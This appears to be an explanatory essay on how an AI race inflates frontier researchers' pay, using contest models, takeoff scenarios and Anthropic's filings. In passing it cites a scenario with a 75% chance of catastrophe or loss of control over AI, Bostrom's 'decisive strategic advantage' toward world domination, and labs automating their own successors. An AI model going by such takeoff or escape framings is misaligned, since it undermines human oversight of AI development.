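# The race premium in AI researchers' pay

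## What is a race premium, and why does it matter how we read researchers' pay?

Frontier labs are companies, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, that train AI models at or near the most capable level. They compete for a small pool of researchers, and their offers to the best researchers have climbed to sums that once went to athletes and company founders. In *Million-dollar salaries, billion-dollar stakes*, Mealha (2026) estimated that perhaps a few hundred people can build frontier systems at scale. One possible reason for the high offers is a race premium, the part of a researcher's value to a lab that exists only because the researcher changes the lab's odds against its rivals. This premium can grow and raise pay even if researchers' output stays the same.

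Suppose pay at frontier labs doubles within a year. A natural guess is that the work itself has changed, and that AI now lets a good researcher achieve much more. Wei Xiaokang, a former head of recruiting at the Chinese technology companies ByteDance and Meituan, leans toward this view. According to 凤凰网's *前字节、美团招聘负责人：给顶尖大模型人才开1亿元年薪“不贵”* (2026), Wei called 100 million yuan a year "not expensive" for the very best model builders, because training a model costs tens of billions and the team's efficiency may decide whether it succeeds. He also thinks AI is widening the gap in economic value between top and ordinary staff.

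In Freethink's *Silicon Valley has entered its superstar engineer era*, Rohit Krishnan explained the high pay without assuming any change in people's abilities. He argued that the first company to build artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches or surpasses people at most cognitive tasks, could become the most valuable in history, and that companies will pay whatever it takes to be first. Wei's account and Krishnan's both predict very high pay, but they imply very different things about the state of AI research.

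### Progress, and what progress is worth

A lab gains from hiring as long as the new person's work is worth more to it than the person costs. Economists call the last researcher hired the marginal researcher, and that researcher's value sets the most the lab will pay for one more. The value is a product:

value of one more researcher = progress the researcher adds × what that progress is worth to the lab

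Research productivity, m, can be measured as the number of months by which one researcher's work brings forward the date when the lab reaches a given capability. Better tools raise m, while a race makes each month more valuable without changing m. In a race, reaching the capability earlier not only lets the lab start selling sooner but also improves its chance of finishing ahead.

Published models of the AI race mostly describe compute or effort and leave out wages, so this example uses invented figures, chosen for easy arithmetic. If hiring one more researcher for a year lets a lab release its next model one day earlier, and starting sales a day earlier is worth $2 million, the lab will pay up to $2 million for that year of work.

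If AI tools double the time saved, the researcher brings the model forward by two days, and the ceiling on pay rises to $4 million.

In another variation on the original example, the tools stay as they were, but the lab's managers come to believe that whichever lab gets ahead will win a $100 billion prize, and that arriving a day earlier raises their chance of winning it by one in fifty thousand. That extra chance is worth $2 million, which brings the total value of a day to $4 million. The ceiling is again double its original level, although the researcher still saves only one day.

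| | Days saved | Worth of a day in earlier sales | Worth of a day in better odds | Most the lab would pay | Race premium |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 1 | $2m | $0 | $2m | $0 |
| Better tools | 2 | $2m | $0 | $4m | $0 |
| A race | 1 | $2m | $2m | $4m | $2m |
| Better tools and a race | 2 | $2m | $2m | $8m | $4m |

Someone who sees only that the ceiling went from $2 million to $4 million cannot tell better tools from a race. The combined case is more awkward still. There the premium is $4 million, twice what the race alone would produce, because a researcher who saves two days also shifts the odds twice as far. So even a growing race premium does not prove that the race has become fiercer. (All of these are ceilings. How much of a ceiling reaches the researcher's bank account depends on bargaining, and on how many other people could do the job.)

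### The prize, the lead and the takeoff

The example uses made-up numbers for the size of the prize and the amount by which a day changes the odds. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) defines both exactly in a model of three competing labs, though these labs choose how much compute to put into research and don't hire anyone.

The prize, written Π, is the extra value a lab gains by winning rather than losing. In Gan's baseline, the prize is three times the value that each lab keeps whether it wins or loses. A lab that would be worth $100 billion if it lost would therefore be worth $400 billion if it won, making the prize $300 billion. The prize is commercial, and the lab that arrives first does not automatically get it.

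How much arriving first helps depends on two further quantities. A lead is the number of months by which one lab is ahead of another in reaching the same capability. Decisiveness, written κ, is how strongly a lead of a given length changes the odds of winning. If κ is zero, a lead doesn't change the odds at all. If κ is very high, the race is winner-take-all, and the first lab to arrive is almost certain to win. In between, being early helps, but customers can still switch to a later model. With the value that Gan uses, 0.075 per month, a lab one year ahead of two level rivals has a 55% chance of winning, compared with one third if all three were level. Gan chose this value to make racing labs in the model spend half their compute on research, and nobody has measured it.

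The prize could be so large, or a few months so important, if there is a takeoff, a period in which AI progress speeds up sharply because AI does much of the AI research. CSET's *When AI Builds AI* traces the idea to the computer scientist I. J. Good, who wrote in 1964 that the first smarter-than-human machine would set off an "intelligence explosion". In a modern version, Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* argues that soon after AI systems can do AI research on their own, it should be possible to run orders of magnitude more of them than there are leading human researchers, and that they could find software improvements without waiting for new chips.

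Gan's illustrative takeoff begins with AI that automates machine-learning engineering and ends with AI that beats human scientists in every field. Labs at full speed take 18 months to get from start to finish, and they reach the halfway point only after about 15. A lab with a three-month lead would therefore finish when its rival was about halfway through.

Epoch AI's *The economics of superstar AI researchers* (2026) acknowledges uncertainty about exactly what the labs are racing towards. The goal often seems to involve automating large parts of human labour, which could be worth tens of trillions of dollars a year. With a prize that large, anything that improves a lab's chances even a little might be worth a lot. The prospect can therefore affect what a researcher is worth even if no lab is sure of it.

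Hiring a researcher can also shift the odds by keeping that person from a rival. The Chinese commentator 宁 (2026), in *AI 人才的天价年薪，定价权握在买方账本手里*, describes buyers who set a bid by estimating how much they would lose if a competitor got the person. A researcher's denial value is what a lab gains because the researcher is not working for a rival. It belongs to the race premium, since a lab without rivals would pay nothing for it. 宁 also treats very high pay as insurance against expensive failures, such as a training run that collapses and has to start again. Pay for that insurance is not part of the premium, because a researcher who prevents a failed run adds progress in the ordinary sense and would be worth paying even if the lab had no competitors.

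### Why people look to pay for signs of automated research

Forecasters and governments would like to know how much AI research AI now does, if any, but the direct evidence is uncertain. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), a forecast by the AI Futures Project, draws on several estimates of how much AI speeds up people's work. In an April 2026 survey, Anthropic's staff reported an average speedup of four times for coding. One researcher privately estimated 1.7 times for AI research labour as a whole. A study by METR, which evaluates AI models, found between 1.04 and 1.2 times, but METR thought this was too low because people who expected AI to help them were less willing to take part.

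By November the evidence for a real change had become stronger. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) started from a newer METR estimate that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, and concluded that AI alone accounted for a speed-up of about 1.7 times. METR would not have been surprised by a total speed-up anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. Higher productivity is therefore a serious explanation for high pay. Because these ranges are so wide, pay is also attractive as evidence, since a salary is a sum that a company has actually agreed to pay.

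*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes measures for tracking automation inside AI labs, two of which involve pay. The first uses the spread of salaries as one proxy for how much researchers' performance varies. A widening spread could mean that AI tools have become powerful enough for researchers who use them well to pull ahead of those who don't. The second is compute's share of all spending on AI research, since a rising share could mean that machines are taking over work from staff. A race premium would distort both measures. It could widen the spread of salaries with no change in performance. For a given compute budget, it would also raise the wage bill and so lower compute's share, making a lab look less automated than it is.

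Even without a race, automation can raise or lower pay. *O-Ring Automation* (Gans and Goldfarb, 2026) explains how it can raise pay. In the paper's model, a product needs many tasks whose qualities multiply, so one badly done task lowers the quality of the whole product. When a machine takes over some tasks, the worker moves the freed time to the ones that remain, and automating one task changes the return to automating the others. Labour income can rise during partial automation because the remaining bottlenecks become more valuable. For example, a researcher might write code, run experiments and decide which experiments to run. Once AI writes the code and runs the experiments, the researcher spends the whole week on the decisions, and each good decision guides far more work than it used to.

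The effect can reverse when AI becomes good at the decisions too. Lifland and colleagues forecast that a "superhuman AI researcher" will likely arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development. They describe this as roughly the point when a company would rather fire all its human researchers and rely on AI than keep the world's best human team without any AI. That comparison is between AI alone and people alone, so it does not show how much one person adds to a lab that has both. But that amount seems unlikely to stay high for long afterward.

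Pay can also fall well before AI replaces anyone. EIG's *The Last Ten Per Cent*, drawing on work by the economists Autor and Thompson, describes technology that removes the most demanding part of a job. More people can then do the rest, and wages may fall while employment rises. The same might happen in research if AI took over the rare skill of judging which experiments are worth running and left people to check the results.

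Demand also matters. In Imas's *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?*, the outcome for an occupation depends on how many tasks the job contains and how much more of the product people buy when it gets cheaper. A lab's product is progress, and a lab in a race would presumably buy much more of it. The economist Ioana Marinescu estimates in Business Insider's *The AI pay boost could peak sooner than you think, professor says* that wage growth may slow once AI has automated about a third of cognitive tasks. Her estimate concerns wages in general, and a frontier lab could easily differ.

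People can therefore draw opposite conclusions from the same salary. vlad.build's *The Last to Be Automated* responds to people who cite $500,000 salaries for OpenAI's software engineers as proof that talk of automating programming is overblown. It argues that the people building the automation will be the last to be replaced by it, and that their value should soar until then. This seems right as far as it goes, but the post gives two different kinds of reason for the increase. One is that better tools give top performers more leverage, which is a claim about productivity. The other is that employing these people might decide whether a company reaches artificial general intelligence first, which would hold even if the tools were useless.

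Forecasts of AI takeoff depend partly on why top researchers earn so much more than average ones. Epoch AI points out that if a hundredfold gap in pay reflected a hundredfold gap in ability, simulating a top researcher would speed up AI research far more than simulating an average one. The advantage would be much smaller if much of the gap exists because small differences in ability lead to large differences in pay in some markets. Any part of the gap that is a race premium also shouldn't be read as a difference in ability.

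### Two meanings of a decisive lead

People who say that leads in AI are becoming decisive may mean that small leads now matter more, so that a month's lead shifts the odds a lot rather than slightly. This is a rise in κ. Between closely matched labs it pushes pay up, because each day a researcher saves adds more to the lab's chance of winning the prize.

They may instead mean that one particular lab has a secure lead, meaning it is so far ahead that it is almost certain to win. One more researcher then hardly changes the odds, whether the leader or a lab far behind hires them, so the race premium shrinks even though the prize is as large as ever. Similarly, a political party will spend heavily to win over a few hundred voters if they might decide who governs, but hardly anything if it is forty points ahead.

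The two meanings are easy to confuse, partly because a rise in κ can make a lead secure. If each month of lead counts for more, so do the months a lab is already ahead, and an advantage that used to leave the race open may nearly decide it. So news that leads matter more should raise pay when the labs are level and may lower it when one is already ahead.

The market will probably reprice the premium as soon as the race ends or the bottleneck moves elsewhere. A secure lead would end the race in this sense, even before anyone had collected the prize. Pay could then drop in the middle of a takeoff even if AI had not replaced any researchers.

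## Could a small lead decide the AI race, and do the companies believe it?

People who describe the AI race as winner-take-all often conflate three claims: the prize is huge, a small lead decides who gets it, and the winner keeps it. Any of these can be true while the others are false. Electricity was worth an enormous amount, yet no one company got most of the gains. A hundredth of a second can decide an Olympic sprint, and the winner may still lose to the same people a month later.

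The difference affects what a lab would pay. In the earlier example, a day's head start was worth $2 million in better odds of winning a $100 billion prize. Suppose the $100 billion is what the winner makes over its rivals in a single year. If the rivals catch up after that year, the day is still worth $2 million. If the winner stays ahead for ten years, the prize comes to $1 trillion and the day is worth $20 million (somewhat less in practice, since later money is worth less than money now). If arriving early doesn't change who wins, the day is worth only the earlier sales it brings, however large the prize.

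The claim about small leads needs the most defending. In most industries, a head start of a few months decides little. People who expect AI to be different usually argue that AI may come to do the research itself.

### How automated research could stretch a lead

Suppose Lab A is three months ahead of Lab B when A's models become good enough to make its research ten times as fast. B takes another three months to reach that level, and in that time A makes as much progress as it would have made in thirty months at the old pace. The table shows progress in months at the old pace, starting from the level at which the speed-up begins.

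| Months since A's speed-up | A's progress | B's progress | Gap in progress | Gap on the calendar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −3 | 3 | 3 months |
| 3 | 30 | 0 | 30 | 3 months |
| 6 | 60 | 30 | 30 | 3 months |
| 12 | 120 | 90 | 30 | 3 months |

By month three, the gap in progress has grown from three months to thirty. A customer comparing A's model with B's would see a difference roughly as large as the one between GPT-4 and GPT-5, which OpenAI released about 29 months apart, in March 2023 and August 2025. Yet B still reaches every level exactly three months after A did. That would hold even if research kept getting faster, because B would speed up in the same way three months later.

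Much depends on what A can do in three months with a far better model, and on whether B can undo it after catching up. Building data centres and persuading large customers to reorganise their work take time, and faster AI research may not speed them up much. A is better placed if it can quickly earn money from the model and use it to buy up scarce chips, or if the model makes discoveries that A can patent or keep secret.

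The calendar gap changes only if B moves along the path at a different speed from A, and chips are one likely reason it might. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* says current trends point to AI that can design its own successor, but only "given enough compute". Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's warning over AI self-improvement has a hidden message* also stresses that faster development needs more compute. If B had more chips than A and ran its research at twelve times the old pace against A's ten, it would close the thirty-month gap in fifteen months. If B had fewer chips and managed only eight times the old pace, it would fall another two months behind every month.

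The table also assumes that progress doesn't get harder. Suppose AI makes research work ten times as fast, but each new advance takes twice as much work as the last: two months at the old pace, then four, then eight. In its first three months A does thirty months of work, which is enough for four advances (2 + 4 + 8 + 16 = 30). Three months later B has made the same four. By then A has done another thirty months of work, but its fifth advance takes thirty-two, so A hasn't quite finished it. Its lead has shrunk from four advances to less than one. If each advance made the next one easier, as in a software intelligence explosion, the lead would grow.

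Labs are still far from the tenfold case. Lifland and colleagues credit AI with speeding up progress about 1.7 times. At that rate, a three-month lead is worth about five months of progress at the old pace.

### Bostrom's decisive strategic advantage

In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom called the extreme version of this idea a "decisive strategic advantage", meaning that a project's technology and other strengths put it far enough ahead to achieve complete world domination. Bostrom compares the length of the takeoff with the length of the lead. If a takeoff lasts days or weeks, the first project will almost certainly finish before the next one starts. If it lasts many years, several projects will probably go through it at the same time. If it lasts months, either outcome is possible, because in past technology races the nearest follower was typically a few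 months to a few years behind.

Gan's illustrative takeoff lasts 18 months, which puts it in this uncertain middle. Progress speeds up so much toward the end that when the leader finished, a rival three months behind would still have about half the progress left to make. The rival would then make it in the next three months.

In Bostrom's concept, the winner could also keep its lead, because a project that dominated the world could stop anyone from catching up. A smaller lead may not last. For example, the United States was the only country with atomic bombs for four years, until the Soviet Union tested one in 1949.

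A lab's managers could think world domination is far-fetched and still pay a race premium, because they could believe that a month's lead is worth billions of dollars. A lab could win a commercial prize like Gan's by becoming the main supplier of AI for a few years.

### What Anthropic has told investors

Anthropic has made some of the clearest statements about the race, because it has twice had to explain to investors why they should give it money. In early 2023 it was a small company trying to raise billions. That April, TechCrunch, which had obtained its pitch, reported that Anthropic expected the companies with the best models of 2025 and 2026 to be "too far ahead for anyone to catch up in subsequent cycles". According to the Future of Life Institute's *Leading figures condemn Anthropic for reckless race to recursive self-improvement* (2026), the pitch also promised a "next-gen algorithm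 for AI self-teaching", which connected Anthropic's own plans to AI that improves itself.

It is too early to judge the forecast, since the cycles after the 2025 and 2026 models are only beginning. But Anthropic was itself behind OpenAI when it made the pitch. It estimated that training its planned model would take about 10²⁵ calculations. Epoch AI has since estimated that OpenAI used roughly twice that for GPT-4, which was already on sale. Three years later Anthropic had caught up, and in the spring of 2026 it overtook OpenAI as the most valuable AI lab, at $965 billion, according to Fortune (2026).

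That did not settle the race either. That autumn, the AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) reviewed Anthropic's finances in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*. He found that the company had struggled in the third quarter relative to OpenAI and others, and attributed this partly to a "rough patch" in how good its models were in practice compared with theirs. If the forecast meant that one lab would pull away from all the others, it looks wrong so far.

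It referred to "companies" in the plural, though, and a small group might still be pulling away from everyone else. The Information reported that two start-ups pursuing self-improving AI, Recursive Superintelligence and Inherent, had raised $650 million and $50 million. Some investors evidently think newcomers can catch up with the established labs. But *Inside Anthropic's massive — and wild — IPO prospectus* (Fried, 2026) reports that Anthropic's payments to SpaceX for computing could reach $3.1 billion a month. At that rate $650 million would last less than a week, so the start-ups' funding is weak evidence that they can catch up.

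A prospectus is a better source than a leaked pitch because a company selling shares to the public can be liable for false statements in its prospectus. Anthropic filed its prospectus, *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), on October 26. In Mowshowitz's reading, the core of the business plan is "closing the loop", Anthropic's phrase for having AI build and train its own successors, and the company claims it will lose to its rivals if it doesn't manage this.

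That is a strong paraphrase. *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026) gives a milder version, in which success depends "in large part" on developing the best frontier intelligence. Anthropic does seem to be acting on the plan. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) quotes the company as telling investors that its models "increasingly perform our research". In September, Anthropic said that Claude was leading 26% of its model research and development, under human supervision (Huamani and Ortutay, 2026, *Will AI models achieve the ability to improve autonomously?*).

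Even on Mowshowitz's reading, the claim is weaker than it sounds, because a company can lose by failing to automate even if no company wins by automating first. A bank that refused to buy computers in the 1970s would have lost out to banks that had them, but the first bank to install one didn't take over the industry. If all the frontier labs automate their research within a few months of each other, Anthropic's statement could be true and its lead could still matter little. The bolder prediction in the 2023 pitch was that nobody would be able to catch the companies in front.

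Anthropic went further in an amended filing a week later. 凤凰网's *Anthropic警示：AI递归自我改进近在眼前* (2026) reported that the company told investors it may soon meet its own definition of dramatic acceleration caused by AI. It based this on internal estimates and on what it expects of its next models, and had concluded that no existing model met the definition. It also admitted that it had previously noticed large increases in the speed of its research only after they had happened. But it doesn't intend to let Claude design frontier models entirely on its own without effective human oversight, even if that becomes technically possible. That commitment would be very hard to keep for a company that thought every day's delay might lose it the race.

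There are reasons to discount all of this. As 凤凰网 notes, a sceptic would say that a prospectus is also publicity, and that a company about to sell shares gains if investors think its technology is about to take off. Fortune reported that observers raised the same suspicion in June, when Anthropic published its account of AI building itself. The company's fiercest critics don't share that suspicion. Max Tegmark, who chairs the Future of Life Institute, accuses Anthropic of boasting to investors that self-improvement is its "competitive advantage". But the institute campaigns against the company, and its case adds little independent evidence of what Anthropic's managers think in private, because much of it rests on the same filing and 2023 pitch.

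There is less evidence about the other labs. OpenAI sponsored a conference on self-improving AI, and The Information reported that researchers from Anthropic and Google DeepMind attended. That suggests the labs take automated research seriously, but it doesn't show how much they think a month's lead is worth.

### How quickly rivals catch up

So far, rivals have tended to catch up quickly. One measure is how far open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, lag behind closed ones. In late 2024, Epoch AI estimated that the best open-weight models were about a year behind the best closed models. In October 2025, using a different method, it estimated an average lag of about three months.

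If open-weight models trail the leader's by three months, a leader whose model can speed up research tenfold would have that speed-up to itself for only about three months. After that, every company with enough chips could use an open-weight model to do the same. But labs don't have to sell their best models, and a leader that kept its strongest system for its own research could be much further ahead than public comparisons suggest.

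First place has also changed hands often. On Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard where people compare two anonymous answers and vote for the better one, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI each held the top spot at some point between March 2024 and February 2025. The margins were often small and the votes measured how much people liked the answers, so the rankings are poor evidence of research ability. But they do show that it was hard for any of these companies to keep a visible lead for even a year.

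Part of the reason is that followers can copy the leader. In distillation, a company puts huge numbers of questions to a rival's model and trains its own model on the answers. Fried reports that between 5% and 7% of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026 came from customers who were breaking its rules or using its models where it doesn't allow them. Some outside experts think much of this was distillation, which would mean that rivals were paying Anthropic for answers that could help them catch up. But distillation needs access to the model, so it works badly against a system the leader never releases.

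People carry knowledge between labs too. Former OpenAI staff founded Anthropic in 2021, which later overtook OpenAI in value. Such departures make a lead less secure because the rival gets some of the ideas without rediscovering them. They can also push pay up, since a lab has a reason to pay staff to stay if it expects them to take its secrets when they leave.

Simulated races have ended in a similar way. In *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics*, Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues (2024) drew lessons from 43 sessions of the game Intelligence Rising, in which participants play governments and AI companies racing to build radically transformative AI. Several teams often built it at the same time, a pattern the researchers call "winners take all rather than winner takes all". Theft of model weights or algorithmic secrets was among the most common events. When one side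 got ahead, the losing side often used military force to stop it from deploying what it had built, so building the AI first didn't guarantee being able to use it.

These games are better evidence about how people behave in a race than about how long leads last. The designers had to decide how quickly each team could progress, and the findings come from the recollections of three people who ran the sessions. Still, the participants had every reason to try to win outright, and they often failed.

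A lead is also harder to keep when customers can easily switch to whichever model is best. Fried reports that many of Anthropic's customers pay for what they use and make no commitment beyond about a year, and Mills notes that they can cut their usage fairly quickly. Nearly half of the company's revenue in the first half of 2026 came through the online marketplaces of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which also compete with it.

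This only partly weakens the case for a race premium. If customers switch easily, a slightly better model may win a lot of business at once, so a small lead matters more while it lasts. Winning that business is worth less because the winner doesn't keep it for long, but there may be another chance to win it a few months later. Anthropic's third quarter may be an example. Its revenue growth slowed to a little under 50% over the quarter, and Mowshowitz thinks the quality of its models relative to others was one of the causes. A researcher who could have prevented the slowdown might have been worth a great deal, even though no company was about to win the race for good.

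Small leads haven't decided much so far, but people were still doing most of the research for nearly all of that time. The argument for decisive leads is about what happens when AI does most of it. Past catch-up times would then be a good guide if followers mainly rely on copying, since copying a model might still take about three months however quickly the original lab produced it, but not if followers have to do the research themselves and can't get the same AI or enough chips to run it.

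### Pay depends on what the buyers believe

A lab has to decide what to offer a researcher long before anyone knows who will win, so a belief that small leads are decisive raises pay by the same amount whether or not it is true. Managers who believe the odds in the earlier example will pay up to $2 million for a day's lead. If leads turn out not to matter, the researcher still keeps the money, at the expense of the lab's shareholders.

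The managers don't have to be certain either. If they think there is only a one-in-ten chance that leads work this way, the day is worth $200,000 in better odds. With a prize of $1 trillion, it is worth $2 million again. People who find the story unlikely could still bid as if it were true, if they think the prize is big enough.

The race premium depends on what managers believe, which may differ from what they tell investors. If they said a small lead could decide the race only to sell shares, and didn't believe it themselves, the story wouldn't change how much a researcher was worth to them. Pay might still rise, because the companies would have more money to spend and more valuable shares to offer.

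The belief can also be partly self-fulfilling. If investors expect the leading lab to win, that lab can raise money more cheaply and buy more chips. Its rivals then take longer than it did to do the same research, and a gap that might have stayed at three months starts to grow.

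## How does a race change what one more researcher is worth?

A manager who believes that small leads matter still has to decide how much a month's lead is worth. In the late 1970s, economists began modelling a similar decision by companies racing to patent the same invention.

### Racing for a patent

In a patent race, several companies look for the same invention, and the first to find it gets the patent. *Market Structure and Innovation* (Loury, 1979) and *Uncertainty, Industrial Structure, and the Speed of R&D* (Dasgupta and Stiglitz, 1980) present early models in which each company decides once how much to invest in research.

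Suppose two drug companies are about to find the same drug at the same time, and each has an even chance of getting the patent, which is worth $1 billion. If one of them spends $100 million to finish a week sooner, patients get the drug a week earlier, which may be worth much less than $100 million. But the company is now certain to get the patent, so its expected revenue rises by $500 million and its rival's falls by the same amount. Dasgupta and Stiglitz found that this kind of competition can make research faster than is best for society.

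The race premium is the same kind of gain. When a researcher improves one lab's chance of winning, the other labs' chances fall by the same total amount. The labs as a group therefore gain nothing, though paying the premium can still make sense for any one of them.

In later models, companies can see who is ahead and respond. Harris and Vickers (1987), in *Racing with Uncertainty*, found that the leader tries harder than the follower and that effort rises as the gap between them closes. Grossman and Shapiro (1985), in *Dynamic R&D Competition*, found the same in a two-stage race, where both companies do more research if the follower catches up. One more success is most likely to change who wins when the companies are nearly level.

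People in experiments follow this pattern only partly. In Kassab and Xie's (2025) laboratory patent races between randomly paired participants, tied players made the most effort on average, leaders made less, and followers made the least. But in an earlier test of Harris and Vickers's model, *Racing with uncertainty: a patent race experiment*, leaders didn't invest more than followers who were still reasonably close, and the size of the gap mostly didn't affect investment in the way the theory predicts. So AI lab managers may not respond to a narrowing gap exactly as a model predicts.

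### Turning a lead into odds

Putting a price on a month also requires a contest function, a formula that turns the rivals' efforts or arrival dates into each one's chance of winning. The economist Gordon Tullock used the best-known kind in 1980 (Skaperdas and colleagues, *Difference-Form Persuasion Contests*, 2016). In its simplest form, a contestant's chance is its share of the total effort. A company that spends $2 million on lobbying against a rival's $1 million has a two-thirds chance of winning. If they spend $11 million and $10 million, the same $1 million lead gives it only a 52% chance, because the ratio of their spending is close to one. Doubling everyone's effort leaves the chances unchanged, which will matter when AI tools make every lab more productive.

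Hirshleifer's *Conflict and rent-seeking success functions* (1989) proposed that the chance of winning might depend instead on the difference between the efforts. An extra $1 million would then help just as much in the second case as in the first. This suits a race between labs, because a three-month lead counts the same whether the takeoff lasts one year or three.

Hirshleifer also pointed out that the result can be either a probability of winning everything or a share of the prize, so a race premium doesn't require a single winner. A lab that expects to end up with a third of a $1 trillion market can make the same calculation as one that expects a one-in-three chance of taking all of it, at least if neither lab minds risk.

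Ewerhart and Sun, in *The n-player Hirshleifer contest*, found that in difference-form contests at most one contestant makes any effort, unless luck plays only a small part. Gan's model uses a contest of this form with three labs. Gan checked numerically that none of the labs would do better by choosing a different pace, but the checks don't rule out other outcomes.

### What a month is worth

Gan gives each lab a weight of e^(−κT), where T is the month in which it arrives. A lab's chance of winning is its weight divided by the total weight of all the labs. Each month of head start multiplies a lab's odds against any one rival by e^κ, which is 1.078 when κ is 0.075.

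Suppose three labs are level, each with a weight of 1 and a one-in-three chance of winning. If one of them arrives a month earlier, its weight rises to 1.078 and the total rises to 3.078. Its chance of winning is then 35.0%, an increase of about 1.7 percentage points.

The same reasoning gives a general formula. Call the lab's weight w and its rivals' combined weight R, so that its chance is p = w/(w + R) and theirs is 1 − p = R/(w + R). A researcher who saves a small number of months, m, raises w by a fraction κm. The lab's chance then goes up by

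κ × m × w/(w + R) × R/(w + R) = κ × p × (1 − p) × m

Multiplying this by the prize gives

race premium = Π × κ × p × (1 − p) × m

Gan derives the change in the odds, but the model doesn't include staff. Using the formula to estimate what a researcher is worth therefore goes beyond Gan's derivation, as do the dollar figures below.

For three evenly matched labs, κ × p × (1 − p) is 0.075 × 1/3 × 2/3, or 0.0167, so a month raises a lab's chance of winning by 1.67 percentage points. If the prize is $1 trillion, a month is worth $16.7 billion, or about $550 million a day. With Gan's values, a day improves the lab's chance by about one in 1,800, compared with one in 50,000 in the invented example at the start.

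A lab that arrives a month earlier also gets its money a month sooner. With a $1 trillion prize, each lab in Gan's model keeps about $333 billion even if it loses, so a lab with a one-in-three chance of winning expects about $667 billion. Gan assumes that money loses 0.25% of its value for each month of waiting, so getting it a month sooner is worth $1.67 billion to the lab, a tenth of what it gains from better odds of winning.

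Gan's figures for compute give a rough idea of how much time one researcher could save. A lab that uses half its compute for research arrives about 3.4 days sooner if it raises that share by one percentage point, which gives it 2% more research compute. If one extra researcher in a team of 1,000 added 0.1% to the lab's research in the same way, the lab would arrive about four hours sooner, and the premium would be about $90 million for the whole takeoff. Nobody knows whether people and chips substitute for each other like this, and a new researcher with no spare chips to use might add much less.

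The race premium also depends on the researcher's work staying inside the lab, because if every lab arrived a month earlier, no lab's odds would change. If rivals can immediately copy half of what a researcher achieves, half the premium disappears. Gan considers an extreme case in which every lab publishes its capability findings at once, so no lab can get ahead and the premium is zero however good the researcher is. The formula also leaves out denial value, since it assumes that hiring the researcher doesn't slow a rival down.

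### Where Gan's value of κ comes from

The $16.7 billion is less precise than it looks because it depends on a value of κ that Gan fitted to a scenario from the AI Futures Project. In that scenario, labs racing through the 18-month takeoff face a 75% chance of a catastrophic failure or a loss of control over AI.

In the model, a catastrophe would wipe out the value of every lab, and going more slowly leaves more time for safety research. At the speed a lab chooses, each month saved reduces its expected gain by 2.75% because of the danger its own haste creates for it. Getting the money sooner offsets only 0.25%. The benefit from racing has to make up the other 2.5% of the $667 billion, or $16.7 billion. That is the amount needed to explain why companies that understood the danger would still run the risk.

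If catastrophe is less likely, the race doesn't have to be worth as much to explain the labs' speed. Gan also reports results for a 25% chance of catastrophe, where each month saved costs a lab only about 0.57%. Having the money sooner is again worth 0.25%, or $1.67 billion a month, so the race has to make up the other 0.32%, or roughly $2.1 billion. If the chance of catastrophe is below about 12%, impatience is enough to explain the labs' speed, and the fit gives no reason to think that leads matter at all.

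So the ten-to-one ratio is no better established than the 75% estimate, and it also depends on managers sharing that estimate. If labs are racing because their managers think the danger is exaggerated, we can infer little about κ from their speed.

The same method can't separate the effects of a large prize from those of decisive leads. If the three labs are worth $2 trillion in total, a $1 trillion prize with κ at 0.075 and a $500 billion prize with κ at 0.15 explain their speed equally well. In both cases, a month is worth $16.7 billion while the labs are level. Once one lab is ahead, the value of κ matters much more.

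### How a more decisive race can lower the premium

Suppose there are only two labs competing for a $1 trillion prize, and one is six months ahead. The table shows what a month is worth to either lab, and what it would be worth if they were level.

| κ per month | Leader's chance of winning | κ × p × (1 − p) | Worth of a month, six months apart | Worth of a month, level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.075 | 61% | 0.018 | $17.8bn | $18.8bn |
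| 0.25 | 82% | 0.037 | $37.3bn | $62.5bn |
| 0.5 | 95% | 0.023 | $22.6bn | $125bn |
| 1 | 99.8% | 0.0025 | $2.5bn | $250bn |

With Gan's value of κ, the six-month gap hardly matters. The premium doubles as κ rises to 0.25, but after that the lead starts to become secure. At κ = 1, a month is worth a hundredth of what it would be if the labs were tied.

For a lead of any length, the premium is highest when the leader has about an 82% chance of winning. A six-month lead reaches that point when κ is about 0.26, and a three-month lead when κ is about 0.51. So if a race became more decisive, pay could start to fall first where leads were longest, while labs that were nearly level kept raising their bids.

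Pay could also become very sensitive to news about who is ahead. At κ = 1, if the follower cut the gap from six months to one, a month would be worth about $197 billion to each lab, up from $2.5 billion.

The formula works for small savings of time, but it can badly understate the value of a breakthrough to a lab that is far behind. Suppose again that κ is 1 and the gap is six months. A discovery that saved the follower five months would raise its chance of winning from 0.25% to 27%, which is worth about $266 billion. Multiplying the formula's value for one month by five gives only about $12 billion. The same discovery would be worth $2.5 billion to the leader, which was almost certain to win anyway. A lab with little hope might therefore still pay a fortune for someone who could plausibly find a new approach, even though it had no reason to pay extra for steady progress.

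In a two-lab race, a small saving of time is worth the same to both labs, because whatever one gains the other loses. Harris and Vickers found instead that the leader tries harder. Adding a third lab brings the result closer to theirs. With Gan's value of κ, a lab that is a year ahead of two rivals that are level with each other gains $18.5 billion from saving another month, while each rival would gain $13.0 billion.

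*Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) describes a model of AI races, published by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman in 2016, in which a secure lead also matters for safety. Each competitor has a capability score and gives up some of it to be safer, and the highest remaining score wins. The leader's level of safety depends on the size of its lead and how bad it considers losing. If losing to a rival is 40% as bad as a disaster, a leader that is 0.1 ahead chooses a safety level of 0.25, which leaves a 75% chance of disaster. With a lead of 0.4 or more, it can be completely safe and still win. A researcher who widened the lead beyond 0.4 would not improve its odds of winning safely.

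### More rivals

When all the labs are level, each one's chance of winning is one divided by the number of labs. The table uses a $1 trillion prize and Gan's value of κ.

| Number of labs | Worth of a month to each lab | Total for all labs |
|---|---|---|
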